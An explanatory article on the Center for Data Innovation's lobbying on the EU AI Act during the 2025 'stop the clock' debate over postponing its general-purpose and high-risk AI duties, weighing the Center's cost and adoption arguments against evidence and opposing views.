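# The Center for Data Innovation and the campaign to "stop the clock" on the EU AI Act

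## The AI Act's deadlines and the Center's record before 2025

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but most of its duties bind companies only from later dates, spread over three years. In 2025 industry groups, companies and some governments asked the EU to push those dates back, a demand known as "stop the clock". In the same months, the Center for Data Innovation (the Center), a technology-policy think tank within the Washington-based Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), pressed for a looser Act, though its demands sometimes differed from the companies'. The European Commission, the EU's executive, first refused a delay but proposed one in November 2025, and an amending law followed in 2026.

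### What the Act requires, and from when

The argument over dates concerned general-purpose AI (GPAI) models and high-risk systems, which carry separate duties.

A GPAI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, can do many different tasks. Its provider must document the model for the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises such models, and for companies that build products on it. The provider must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also evaluate and adversarially test them, mitigate the risks they find, ensure cybersecurity, and report serious incidents. The Center for Data Innovation's *Submission to the Multi-stakeholder Consultation ‘Future-Proof AI Act’* reproduces this list as it appeared in the AI Office's 2024 consultation.

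A high-risk system is an AI system for use in a sensitive area listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, credit or education, or one built into a product covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as a medical device. Software that assesses students or decides school admissions is high-risk, but software that draws up a school's timetable is not. Most of the duties on providers of these systems were already in the Commission's draft of April 2021, which ITIF's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021) summarises. Providers need sound training data, human oversight, and systems that are accurate, robust and secure. They must run a quality management system (a documented set of internal procedures for design, testing and record-keeping), write technical documentation, put the system through a conformity assessment before sale, register it in an EU database and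 monitor it after sale.

Lawyers at the firm Covington set out the original timetable on the firm's blog, Inside Global Tech, in June 2025:

| Application date | Duties that begin to bind |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain AI practices; AI literacy among staff |
| 2 August 2025 | GPAI models |
| 2 August 2026 | High-risk systems under Annex III; transparency duties |
| 2 August 2027 | High-risk systems under Annex I |

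### The documents that were late

The Act set these dates but left out much of the detail companies needed to meet them. For instance, it requires high-risk systems to be accurate but does not specify how accurate a system for sorting job applications must be or how to measure its accuracy. That kind of detail belongs in harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European standards bodies draw up at the Commission's request. A company that follows one is presumed to comply with the matching duty in the Act. A company without a standard to follow can still comply, but it must interpret the law itself and be ready to defend its interpretation to a regulator.

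The nearest equivalent for GPAI models is the code of practice, a voluntary document that providers can follow to show compliance. The Commission also issues guidelines explaining how it interprets the Act's terms.

By mid-2025 the supporting documents were well behind schedule. The Act had set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the code, three months before the GPAI duties began. The drafters missed it after a range of stakeholders objected to the drafts, and the code came out only in July, which left providers a few weeks. The high-risk standards were still unpublished in June, as Inside Global Tech noted, with about fourteen months to go before the Annex III duties. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament's research service, also lists missing guidance and delays in naming the national authorities that would enforce the Act and the bodies that would assess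 conformity. According to the briefing, the Commission's consultations showed that these gaps had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

The case for delay was therefore stronger for high-risk systems than for GPAI models. The GPAI code missed its own deadline but arrived just before the GPAI duties began to apply. Companies with high-risk systems had no comparable guidance, and they were a far larger and more varied group that included small firms with no compliance department.

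### How to stop a legislative clock

To postpone an application date, the Commission has to propose an amending law, and the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, must then both adopt the same text. If they do not do so before the date arrives, the original duty takes effect, even if the Commission has announced a delay.

The EU had just shown that it could postpone rules quickly. On 26 February 2025 the Commission proposed to delay two sets of sustainability rules, one on company reporting and one on "due diligence", the duty to look for human-rights and environmental harm in a company's supply chain. According to the law firm Linklaters (2025), the proposal gave two more years to large companies that had not yet begun reporting and to small listed companies. It delayed the first phase of the due-diligence rules by one year. The Council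 endorsed the text on 26 March, Parliament adopted it on 3 April and the Council gave its final approval on 14 April, according to Rödl's *“Stop-the-clock” Directive* (2025). The process took 47 days, and the Covington lawyers called it one of the fastest EU legislative procedures ever.

The directive passed quickly because governments and members of Parliament had agreed to leave the Commission's text unchanged, an agreement reported in Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts ‘Stop the clock’ directive* (2025). The directive only moved dates, and the dispute over the content of the sustainability rules went into a separate proposal. A bill that both postponed the AI Act and rewrote parts of it would give the two institutions far more to argue about.

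By June, there was little time left even to postpone the GPAI duties without other changes. Parliament's last full session before the summer break fell in the week of 7 July, so Inside Global Tech estimated that Parliament and Council would have to finish negotiating before 10 July to beat the August deadline. It thought this was possible with enough political will, but the Commission had not yet proposed anything. Lawmakers had another year to postpone the high-risk duties.

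### The Center, its parent and its funders

ITIF dates from 2006 and describes itself as independent and nonpartisan. It states its leanings openly, saying that public policy "should almost always err on the side of spurring innovation" and that regulation should reach its goals at the least possible cost. The Center for Data Innovation is one of ITIF's policy centers. Its *About the Center* page gives its mission as promoting "pragmatic public policies" that maximize the benefits of data-driven innovation, and places its staff in Washington, London and Brussels. ITIF (2015) announced the Brussels programme in November 2015, under Paul MacDonnell. More recently, ITIF's *Data Innovation* page has listed Ayesha Bhatti as the Center's head of digital policy for the UK and the EU, and Matthew Kilcoyne as a policy analyst. Daniel Castro, for years the Center's director, became president of ITIF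 in May 2026 (ITIF, 2026).

The Center says only that its supporters include corporations, charitable foundations and individuals. ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists everyone who gave ITIF more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year, but not the amounts. The list includes Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA, as well as drug companies, railways, Walmart and a few family foundations. Several of these donors build general-purpose models, so they have a direct interest in how the EU regulates them. At the time of the Center's first big study of the Act, ITIF's board also included policy executives from Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Facebook. *Big tech tries to derail EU AI policy with ‘warnings’* (2021), a hostile article in The Next Web, named them.

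The EU also runs a Transparency Register, where organisations that lobby its institutions declare their interests. The German campaign group LobbyControl drew on the register for its *Lobby network of the top 20 companies*, in which ITIF appears. This is evidence of a link between ITIF and large companies that lobby in Brussels, but it does not show whether ITIF or the Center has its own entry in the register.

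ITIF rejects the idea that its opinions can be inferred from its funding, and told the Dutch research group SOMO that such reasoning is "reductive", according to SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance*. Corporate funding is in any case a poor guide to whether a particular number is right, and other people checked the calculations behind the Center's best-known number.

### The €31 billion estimate

The Center began opposing the Commission's approach before there was a draft law. In its 2020 response to the Commission's white paper on AI, it objected that the Commission was embracing the precautionary principle, the idea that regulators should act against a possible harm before it is proven. In July 2021, three months after the draft Act appeared, Mueller (2021), then a senior policy analyst at the Center, estimated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and cut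 AI investment by almost a fifth.

Mueller's press release for the Center, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, outlines his calculation. He started from the Commission's own impact assessment and estimated costs of €10.9 billion a year by 2025, excluding lost productivity and the departure of entrepreneurs. He classed more than a third of the economy outside finance, by value, as high-risk. He estimated that one high-risk product would cost a small business with €10 million in turnover up to €400,000. That is about 40 percent of its profits, assuming a profit margin of about 10 percent.

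The underlying cost figures came from a study that the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, had carried out for the Commission with two consultancies. The study had estimated that compliance would add 17 percent to the cost of an AI system. In September 2021, CEPS replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act*. As far as CEPS could tell, Mueller had reached the €31 billion by applying that 17 percent to the upper estimate of all AI investment in Europe between 2021 and 2025. But the main duties apply only to high-risk systems, which CEPS had assumed would be 10 percent of the total and the Commission expected to be between 5 and 15 percent. Not every high-risk provider would pay the full 17 percent either, since companies already test their products for accuracy and do some of the other required work.

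CEPS also disputed the estimate that a third of the economy was high-risk. The Act regulates particular uses within a sector, so classifying software that grades students as high-risk does not make the whole education sector high-risk. CEPS thought the €400,000 figure came from adding two of its own figures: up to €330,000 to set up a quality management system from nothing, and €71,400 a year to maintain it. A company that already had such a system would not pay the first amount, and one that built it once could use it for later products.

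Mueller had already defended his figures against similar complaints from the Commission, in an exchange reported by Tech Monitor. He called the 10 percent share arbitrary. He said the sectors on the high-risk list made up as much as 35 percent of the economy, and that the Act's vague definitions would only increase the share of regulated systems. He argued that the law would protect established firms if they already had quality management systems and new firms did not. He also asked why the EU needed a law at all if companies did most of this anyway. The Commission's spokesperson answered that safety and fundamental rights "cannot be left to the good will of companies".

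Some of this holds up. Nobody knew in 2021 how many systems would count as high-risk, and CEPS acknowledged that researchers could challenge its 10 percent figure. The point about new entrants is also fair, and €400,000 is a defensible ceiling for a start-up's first-year costs if it has no procedures in place, though it is hardly typical. The headline figure of €31 billion is harder to defend. If CEPS reconstructed the method correctly, that figure assumes that all AI investment in Europe goes into high-risk systems, which Mueller did not argue. A 10 percent share would reduce it to about €3 billion, and Mueller's own 35 percent would reduce it to about €11 billion.

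CEPS was defending its own work for a paying client. Niestadt records that when the Commission proposed amending the Act in November 2025, its staff conceded that several compliance costs could be higher than the original impact assessment had estimated. The staff gave no new total, and their concession does not correct the faulty multiplication.

### From "hit pause" to the code of practice

The Center did not reject regulation outright in these years. In its 2021 comments on the draft, *Feedback on the Artificial Intelligence Act proposed by the European Commission*, Mueller agreed that AI should come under a "well-designed regulatory framework". That December, Barczentewicz and Mueller (2021) argued in *More Than Meets The AI* for a narrower definition of an AI system, saying the draft would cover a great deal of ordinary software.

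When EU negotiators reached political agreement on the Act in December 2023, Castro, speaking as vice president of the Center's parent organisation, ITIF, said that lawmakers "should have hit pause on any legislation" until they understood what they were regulating (ITIF, 2023). He was objecting to the EU legislating so early, not asking it to postpone the dates in a law it had already passed.

Once the Act was in force, the Center turned to how the EU would apply it. In September 2024 it answered the AI Office's consultation on the code of practice with six recommendations, which Bhatti summarised in *Comments to the European AI Office on Trustworthy General-Purpose AI Models*. Two dealt with transparency. Bhatti wanted different levels of disclosure for different audiences. A company building on a model needs to know how its developer trained and tested it, but most people would learn little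 from the training data, and publishing it could expose trade secrets. Bhatti also wanted the code to take account of existing sector laws that overlap with it, and to explain how to comply with existing EU copyright law without adding to it.

On systemic risk, the Center asked the AI Office to draw on the work of the international network of AI safety institutes. It also asked the office to separate "actual risk from speculative risk" and aim obligations mainly at harms already observed. This focus would have mattered in practice because some of the dangers that most worry safety researchers, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, are ones they hope to prevent before anybody observes them. The Center answered "N/A" in the parts of the form on how providers should mitigate systemic risks and govern them internally.

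The Center's remaining recommendations were that the code should name AI innovation and adoption as its core focus, and that the AI Office should write it in stages. The Center borrowed the idea of a "minimum viable product", a first version with only the essential functions, from software development. The code would begin with obligations that companies could already meet, and the AI Office would add to them as the technology and research matured. In its submission, the Center noted that the code would apply twelve months after the Act entered into force, and it did not ask for a later date.

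## What the Center asked for in 2025, and its reasons

In 2025 the Commission published a series of plans to get European companies and public bodies to use more AI. The Center responded to each with much the same complaint, that EU rules were hindering adoption. Between April and October its staff asked for a simpler AI Act, relief that included large companies, and eventually a new body with power over the regulators. They did not ask for later dates in any of these statements.

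### From April to October

In the first of the plans, the AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025, the Commission promised more computing power, better data, training, and support for AI in priority sectors. In *EU's AI Ambitions Take a Step Forward, but Regulatory Reform Must Follow*, Bhatti called the plan "a long-overdue course correction", but "just window dressing" unless the EU also reformed its regulation. Bhatti wanted the EU to simplify both the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its main privacy law, and called simplifying the Act alone "only half the battle". Bhatti did not propose changing any specific article or date.

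The Commission was by then preparing its Apply AI Strategy, a plan for spreading AI through industry and the public sector, and it invited comments. The Center for Data Innovation's *Written Evidence Submission on the European Union’s Apply AI Strategy* (2025), dated 3 June, is its most detailed set of requests from these months. Bhatti, who wrote it, made four recommendations, and three of them had little to do with the Act:

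- a fund to help public bodies buy and run AI systems, alongside InvestAI, the Commission's effort to mobilise €200 billion of AI investment;
- more ways to turn university research into products, such as technology-transfer teams inside the EU's "AI factories";
- priority for sectors that already have shared European pools of data, and a change to the Data Governance Act so that for-profit companies could join data-sharing schemes for the public good.

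The fourth request was to simplify AI regulation for businesses of every size. Bhatti asked for clear guidance on compliance, lighter documentation requirements and broad access to regulatory sandboxes, where a company can test a system under a regulator's supervision. The Commission could have issued the guidance by itself, without an amending law. Bhatti did not suggest postponing the GPAI duties, which were due to apply two months after Bhatti sent the comments.

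The finished strategy appeared in October. On 8 October, ITIF posted a statement by Castro, then the Center's director, titled *Brussels Can’t Fix AI Adoption Without Fixing Its Regulations*. Castro was much harsher than Bhatti had been in June, blaming Europe's slow uptake of AI on a "stifling regulatory climate—starting with the AI Act itself". He predicted that the EU would waste money on adoption targets it could not meet, and he objected to its preference for European suppliers. He wanted the EU to fix "the policies that discourage innovation", but he did not say which parts of the Act should go.

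On 16 October, Bhatti made a more specific proposal in *Wake up, Europe. It’s Time to Get Serious About Innovation*, and it went well beyond simplification. It concerned the "innovation principle", adopted by the EU in 2016, under which EU policy should aim to encourage innovation. The EU meant it to balance the precautionary principle, which the Center had long criticized. According to Bhatti, the innovation principle had failed because it had no legal basis or clear definition, and because many officials did not know it existed. Bhatti proposed giving it the same weight as precaution and setting up a European Innovation Protection Board to enforce it. The board would be able to overrule other EU bodies, including the AI Office, when they did not sufficiently consider innovation.

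Bhatti did not explain who would sit on such a board or what would count as taking too little account. Still, the proposal would change more than a postponement would, because a postponed duty eventually applies in full, while the board could soften the AI Office's decisions for as long as the Act was in force.

### No call to stop the clock

There is no known call by the Center to stop the clock on the AI Act for any length of time. There is also no known reply from the Center to either of the two Commission consultations where such a call would have been most relevant. The consultation on classifying high-risk systems closed on 18 July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on classification of AI systems as high-risk* (2025). The consultation on simplifying the EU's digital rules ran until 14 October, according to IAPP's *AI Act, ePrivacy Directive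 included in European Commission's consultation on digital simplification*. The Center may have asked for a delay in private or in a document that few people noticed, but on the public evidence, the slogan and the proposal for a two-year pause came from other organisations.

In *Until Europe Admits Its Regulatory Mistakes*, the Center welcomed the delay that the Commission proposed in November, but complained that delayed enforcement would "simply kick the can down the road" (Bhatti, 2025). This fits its earlier statements. A delay is enough for a company that accepts the Act's duties but cannot prepare in time. The Center, however, thought many of those duties were mistaken, and a delay leaves them unchanged.

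The Center did support a pause in the United States. In May 2025, Omaar's *A Moratorium on State AI Regulation Would Boost U.S. AI Competitiveness* backed a ten-year block on state AI laws and spoke of "halting EU-style regulation at home". The Senate removed the measure from a spending bill by 99 votes to 1, a result that CEPA's *The Washington Effect* discussed alongside the European debate. On 1 July, Castro urged Congress to revive it as a standalone measure in ITIF's *Loss of AI Moratorium Means No Guardrails Against Costly State AI Laws* (2025). The Center's main argument for the US pause was that fifty states would write fifty sets of rules. This has no close parallel in the EU, where the AI Act is already a single law.

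### Do companies avoid AI because of the Act?

The Center's 2021 estimate of €31 billion was an argument about the cost of compliance. Castro's October statement was about fear, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. Europe lags in adopting AI.
2. It has enough talent and ambition, so these do not explain the lag.
3. Businesses fear that using AI will get them into trouble with regulators, above all because of the AI Act, and many therefore stay away from it.
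4. Spending on skills and promotion cannot remove that fear.
5. The EU must therefore change its rules if it wants companies to use more AI.

Europe does trail the United States, though its use of AI is growing quickly. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, surveys enterprises with at least ten employees. The share using AI rose from 7.7 percent in 2021 to 20 percent in 2025, the latest year available, according to the EU's open-data portal, data.europa.eu. The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* reported that the 2025 figure was 6.5 percentage points higher than the year before, so about half of the growth since 2021 came in the first year after the Act entered into force. EU businesses as a whole are not avoiding AI, though adoption might have grown faster still without the Act.

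Castro's explanation is also hard to reconcile with the differences between countries. In 2025, 42 percent of enterprises used AI in Denmark and 37.8 percent in Finland, compared with 8.4 percent in Poland and 5.2 percent in Romania. The same AI Act applies in all four countries, so it could be holding adoption down everywhere, but it cannot explain why a Danish company is eight times as likely to use AI as a Romanian one.

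Eurostat also asked companies that had considered using AI why they did not use it, and they could give several reasons. *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, by the AI council of the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry, collects the 2025 answers. Lack of expertise was the most common reason, at 70.31 percent, followed by legal uncertainty at 53.61 percent. Concerns about data protection and privacy stood at 52.72 percent, and 17.79 percent said AI would not be useful to them.

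Castro is right that legal worries keep companies from using AI. More than half of the companies that had considered using it but decided not to gave such worries as a reason. But Eurostat's category does not single out the AI Act. A company unsure of the legal consequences may be thinking about liability for the system's mistakes, copyright, or employment law. The data-protection answers point to the GDPR, so the survey fits Bhatti's April statement, which called for simplifying two laws, better than Castro's October statement.

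The claim about talent is weaker. Since 70 percent of these companies cited a lack of expertise, at most 30 percent can have been held back by legal uncertainty without also lacking expertise. For the 70 percent, simpler rules would at best remove the legal uncertainty and leave the lack of expertise in place. Bhatti had recognised this obstacle in June, listing "limited technical expertise" among the barriers that public bodies share with the private sector, along with old infrastructure, tight budgets and uncertainty about what AI would do.

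The survey did not put the question to companies that had never considered AI. Some of them may have stayed away from it because of what they had heard about the Act, which would support the Center's case, but these figures don't show how many.

In October 2025 the Act's high-risk duties, which would affect many more companies than the GPAI ones, had not yet taken effect. Julia Tréhu and Adrienne Goldstein of the German Marshall Fund, a transatlantic think tank, concluded that the Act was unlikely to explain much of Europe's lag because many of its provisions were not yet in force. They pointed instead to fragmented capital markets, energy costs, the difficulty of keeping talent, and access to computing power and data. Their report, summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99*, came out of a study tour for American state legislators, so it rests on conversations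 with officials, companies and researchers rather than a measurement of the Act's effects. The Next Web's *Why EU business AI adoption is rising and still not catching up* similarly granted that there was "something to" the regulatory explanation but gave more weight to scarce skills and capital, noting that about three-quarters of the world's AI venture capital in 2025 went to American firms.

The timing objection does not defeat Castro's argument, because a duty can change behaviour before it applies. A hospital or bank that expects to use a system for ten years will ask what the law will require in year two, and it may wait if nobody can answer. But the objection does limit the argument to companies planning a use that the Act will regulate heavily, and those seem to be a minority. The most common use of AI among European enterprises in 2025 was analysing written text, followed by producing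 images, video or audio. Most work of that kind is not high-risk, although software that reads job applications is.

Some companies may fear the Act even though its heavier duties do not apply to them. Their fear would slow adoption just as much, but what they need is better information. Bhatti's June request for clear guidance addresses that problem. A delay alone would not, and it might make the problem worse, because companies would spend longer knowing that duties were coming without knowing what they involved. Supporters of a delay had a stronger argument, which was that the standards and guidance were missing.

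### Relief for large developers

The Commission wanted simplification mainly for small and medium-sized companies and for "mid-caps", the next size up. In the June comments, Bhatti agreed that these companies had the most trouble finding money and expertise, but argued that relief for them alone would not work. According to Bhatti, large AI developers, many of them from outside the EU, launch products late in the EU because they face legal uncertainty and obligations that vary between member states. This delays the smaller companies that build on those products. Bhatti therefore concluded that simplification should also cover larger firms, "including those developing foundational models".

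European companies do buy their AI almost entirely from American cloud providers, as The Next Web observed. The claim that regulation delays the products is weaker. Bhatti supported it with a footnote citing two news reports from April 2025. Euronews reported that Google had an AI feature on hold in most EU countries because of "strict rules". The Dutch site Innovation Origins reported that Meta had excluded the EU from the multimodal models in its Llama 4 family, which handle images as well as text.

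Bhatti did not say which rules were responsible in either case, and several could have been. The GDPR limits how companies may use personal data, including to train models. The Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest platforms, restricts how a search engine can favour its owner's other services. Both already applied in April 2025. The AI Act's duties for GPAI models did not begin until August, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them only a year after that, as the Future of Life Institute's newsletter notes. The Act may have contributed to Google's and Meta's decisions if they were looking ahead, but neither example establishes that it did.

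Google's feature was on hold in most member states, which implies that Google offered it in some. The AI Act has the same text in every member state, so differences in language, national law or how national authorities enforce the rules would explain a partial launch more easily.

Meta has since made the general point itself. In a position paper filed in the German parliament's lobby register, it reported "significant product delays" and services it never launched in Europe, and linked both to the EU's regulatory environment in general. It also named ITIF among its "authoritative third-party sources". The evidence is partly circular, because ITIF's own Center had cited Meta's decision on Llama 4 as a sign that the rules were too heavy. Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, also donate to ITIF. The delays may still be real, but a company that withholds a product gains an argument against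 the rules it blames, so its explanation needs independent support.

If the GDPR or the Digital Markets Act was the obstacle, a lighter or delayed AI Act would not have brought either product to Europe sooner.

Late products also don't explain why small companies in particular use so little AI, because large European companies go without the same products. The share of large companies using AI grew by 13.9 percentage points between 2024 and 2025, compared with 5.8 points for small ones, according to the website AI World. The gap between the two groups widened from 24 points in 2023 to 38 in 2025. This fits a shortage of staff and money at small companies better than a shortage of products.

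Not every burden on a large developer gets passed down to its customers, either. Some of the Act's duties exist for the customers' benefit. A small company that builds a recruitment tool on a GPAI model needs the provider's documentation to meet its own high-risk duties. Cutting duplicate paperwork for developers could help everyone, as the Center argued, but if developers documented less for their customers, a small company would have to find out for itself how the model behaves, or do without it.

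## Industry allies, opponents and the Commission's refusal, June to October 2025

Governments, trade associations and companies began pressing for a delay in earnest in June 2025, two months before the GPAI duties were due to apply. Like the Center, most of them thought EU rules were holding European AI back. They disagreed about which duties to postpone, for how long, and whether to rewrite the Act in the meantime.

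### Who asked for a delay, and of what

Poland, which held the Council's rotating presidency, brought the idea to the other governments. Its paper for the 6 June meeting of telecommunications ministers, *Outcomes of the discussions on simplification activities in the digital field* (Council of the European Union, 2025), lists suggestions that Poland had collected from stakeholders, mostly industry groups. One was to postpone technology laws whenever "compliance tools like standards are not available", using the "stop-the-clock" mechanism from the sustainability rules.

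Dariusz Standerski, Poland's deputy digital minister, said the duties should be delayed only if the standards or the code of practice were not ready, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU AI models rules should be delayed if code not ready*. He warned that companies helping to write the standards might put off the work if the duties were postponed. He admitted that a legislative proposal would come too late for GPAI models, since their duties began in August and nobody expected a proposal before the last quarter of the year. He suggested an informal deal in which the Commission would not take governments to court for failing to implement the rules.

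Other ministers were less cautious. The Czech Republic proposed postponing some parts of the Act by another two years, and Germany was open to later deadlines because the standards were late, according to heise online's *AI Regulation*.

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, backed Poland the same day. Writing for the Chamber, Helzer and Torres (2025) complained that the AI Office was not fully operational and that guidance was missing. They also called the Act vague, expensive and hardest on American developers. More time would have fixed only the first two problems. They put a small firm's initial costs at €300,000 to €400,000 and attributed the range to the EU's impact assessment. Mueller had published the upper figure for the Center in 2021, and CEPS had disputed it.

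On 26 June, as EU leaders met in Brussels, the trade association CCIA Europe called for a pause "until all missing elements are in place". Its press release, *AI Act* (2025), gives no end date.

The best-known request came on 3 July from the EU AI Champions Initiative, a coalition of European companies led by the investment firm General Catalyst. The copy of its letter on the initiative's website has 58 names, including the heads of Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz and the French AI developer Mistral. Press reports gave between 45 and 50, probably because some people signed later. The list in RCR Wireless News' *Major European enterprises urge EU to ‘stop the clock’ on AI Act*, for instance, lacks Freepik and Photoroom. The signatories asked for a two-year pause on both the GPAI and the high-risk duties. They wanted the time partly to prepare and partly "for further simplification of the new rules",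 so they were hoping for lighter duties after the pause.

Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister who wrote a 2024 report on European competitiveness, proposed a narrower pause in September. It would cover only the high-risk stage, "until we better understand the drawbacks" (Nugent, 2025, *Draghi joins calls to pause EU AI Act*). Denmark had by then taken over the Council presidency, and on 10 October its digital minister, Caroline Stage Olsen, defended a pause because the high-risk standards were late. "If they can't comply, what's the point?" she said of companies. Stieffatre's *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause*, which quotes her, also lists the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Portugal as supporters.

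Four days later Meta (2025) went further than any of them, asking the Commission to pause the whole Act, delete the chapter on GPAI models and narrow the high-risk rules.

### Can companies comply without the standards?

Nearly all of these requests relied on the argument that companies cannot comply with rules when the standards and guidance explaining them do not exist.

The standards for high-risk systems were indeed late, as a Danish note to the other governments confirmed on 23 September, according to Agence Europe's *EU27 remain divided over potential postponement of implementation of AI Act*. At a Commission briefing in July, a journalist had said they would be completed in summer 2026, and the spokesperson offered no other date. On that schedule, companies would have had at most a few weeks before the first high-risk duties applied on 2 August 2026.

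Saying that companies "cannot comply" without the standards is still too strong, because the standards are optional. Complying without them is hard for a small firm, but postponing the duties was not the only way to help. Meta itself suggested letting companies rely on existing quality-management frameworks until the standards were finished. Poland asked the Commission to recognise alternatives to the missing standards. CADE's *Poland seeks delay of EU AI Act penalties for high-risk systems* reports that Poland also asked it to postpone the penalties, in which case the duties could still have started on time.

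In EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), civil-society groups opposed to a delay also held industry "mainly responsible" for the late standards. They cited research on industry's influence over the drafting, but that influence does not show that industry slowed the work. Stage Olsen blamed the public authorities. Even if some companies did slow the drafting, most of the firms that would have to follow the standards had no part in writing them.

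The argument was much weaker for GPAI models. The code of practice came out on 10 July, a week after the Champions' letter and three weeks before the duties applied. A few hours before its release, Caroli and Uuk (2025) argued in *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready* that the duties had never depended on the code. Articles 53 and 55 of the Act set out the duties, companies had known the date for a year, and a provider could show compliance in other ways. Neither author was neutral. Laura Caroli had advised a member of the European Parliament on AI, and Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which took part in drafting the code.

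Companies had just three weeks to adapt their procedures to a new document, but Caroli and Uuk noted that only a handful faced the strictest rules, that many of those had already published safety frameworks, and that no company could be fined for another year. Draghi wanted a pause for high-risk systems, but said in September that the code and the Commission's August guidelines had "clarified responsibilities".

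By October Meta was mostly making a different complaint about GPAI models. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a count of arithmetic steps. Meta objected that developers cannot measure this number precisely and that it is a poor indicator of how much harm a model could do. It also objected that the Act requires testing by "standardised protocols", although researchers have not agreed on any. That objection still concerns missing standards, but a two-year delay would resolve it only if researchers agreed on protocols in that time.

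### The case for keeping the dates

Forty-three organisations, including the digital-rights network EDRi and the consumer federation BEUC, and nine individuals signed the joint letter of 9 July. They wanted the Commission to enforce the Act on schedule and leave its text unchanged. In their view, a package presented as simplification had gutted the sustainability laws it touched. They worried that the same could happen to the AI Act, because the Champions wanted to simplify it during the pause.

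Their main concern was the people the Act is supposed to protect. The Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties) warned in *Digital Omnibus Simplification Must Not Be Tool for Deregulation* (2025) that companies would go on selling new systems during a pause without the checks the Act requires, such as an assessment of a system's effects on fundamental rights. Under Article 111 of the Act, most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. If the exemption's cutoff date moved with the application date, a hiring tool launched during a two-year pause could stay outside the rules for years afterwards.

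Caroli and Uuk, like Liberties, also argued that a delay would penalise companies that had prepared in good faith. A company that has already paid for testing and documentation loses ground to a competitor that waited. If the duties eventually apply unchanged, the company has only spent the money sooner than necessary, but if lawmakers use the pause to remove some of them, part of the money was wasted. But a company that prepared before the standards existed might have to redo some of the work anyway.

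Supporters of a delay said it would provide legal certainty, and opponents said it would create uncertainty. Some evidence for the opponents came from a round table that the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe held with regulators, governments and NGOs on 22 September. Stieffatre reports that the organisation described a "vicious circle" in which talk of a pause can lead governments to put off naming the authorities that will enforce the Act, and the missing authorities then become another reason for a pause. A quick decision either way would have ended this, but months of speculation made it worse.

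Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told an IAPP event that a delay was acceptable, but that a long one would deprive the law of "the momentum it needs to work".

### Critics who thought a pause too little

In *Should the EU Pause its AI Act?*, Fredrik Erixon of the Brussels think tank ECIPE accepted that a pause might give regulators time to write clearer guidance and might signal to investors that Europe was open to AI. But he thought that one or two years would be far too short to close Europe's gap in AI investment, and that postponing the law would not improve it. He preferred to cancel the Act and write a better one, as part of a review of all EU rules that affect AI, including the GDPR and the Digital Markets Act. He did not estimate what this would achieve, and said it was a "hunch" that changing the AI Act alone would make little difference.

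Thibault Schrepel, a law professor at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, objected to the Act's rigidity. In *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union's AI Act*, published in The Regulatory Review, he proposed writing triggers for revision into the law. Regulators would collect data on the law's effects, and lawmakers would have to revise it when a measure such as reported incidents or small companies' compliance costs passed a set threshold. A long pause would make this hard to do, because a law that has not taken effect produces no such data.

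Both were closer than the July signatories to the Center, which also cared more about changing the rules than about postponing them.

### Links between the Center and the campaign

Three of ITIF's donors, Alphabet, Apple and Meta, are also members of CCIA Europe, according to IAPP. Meta's March 2026 position paper names ITIF as a source and also cites the Champions' letter.

Some of their proposals were also similar. On 14 October Meta asked the EU to make innovation a core objective for every digital regulator, and two days later Bhatti proposed a board to enforce the innovation principle. The timing proves little, because the idea was already circulating. Poland's June paper had included a duty for regulators to consider innovation and growth.

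Neither the Center nor ITIF signed the Champions' letter, and neither is on the list of associations at the round table that Poland held in April while preparing its paper. The list includes the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association whose name is easily confused with ITIF's. Common donors and similar ideas do not establish coordination, so the Center was an ally of these groups only in that it wanted similar things, and its public demands on the delay differed from theirs.

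### The Commission's answer

The Commission at first seemed open to a delay. In early June, Henna Virkkunen, its vice-president responsible for technology, said it "must not rule out postponing certain parts" if the standards were late, according to Stieffatre in *AI Act, CCIA Europe calls for temporary suspension of implementation of regulation*.

On 4 July, the day after the Champions' letter, the spokesperson Thomas Regnier appeared to rule out a delay. In the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025), he told reporters that there was no "stop the clock", no "grace period" and no "pause". Parliament and the Council had written the dates into the Act, he said, so the Commission legally had to enforce them and there was "very little we can do about it".

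That was accurate about the law as it stood, but the Commission could propose changing it, and Regnier did not rule that out. He said the Commission could discuss when signatories would start applying the code, and he pointed to a simplification package due later in the year. Virkkunen had told Politico that week that she would decide by the end of August whether to delay the high-risk rules, according to Pinsent Masons' *Call for delay to EU rules on GPAI models and ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025). Regnier did not contradict her when asked about the interview.

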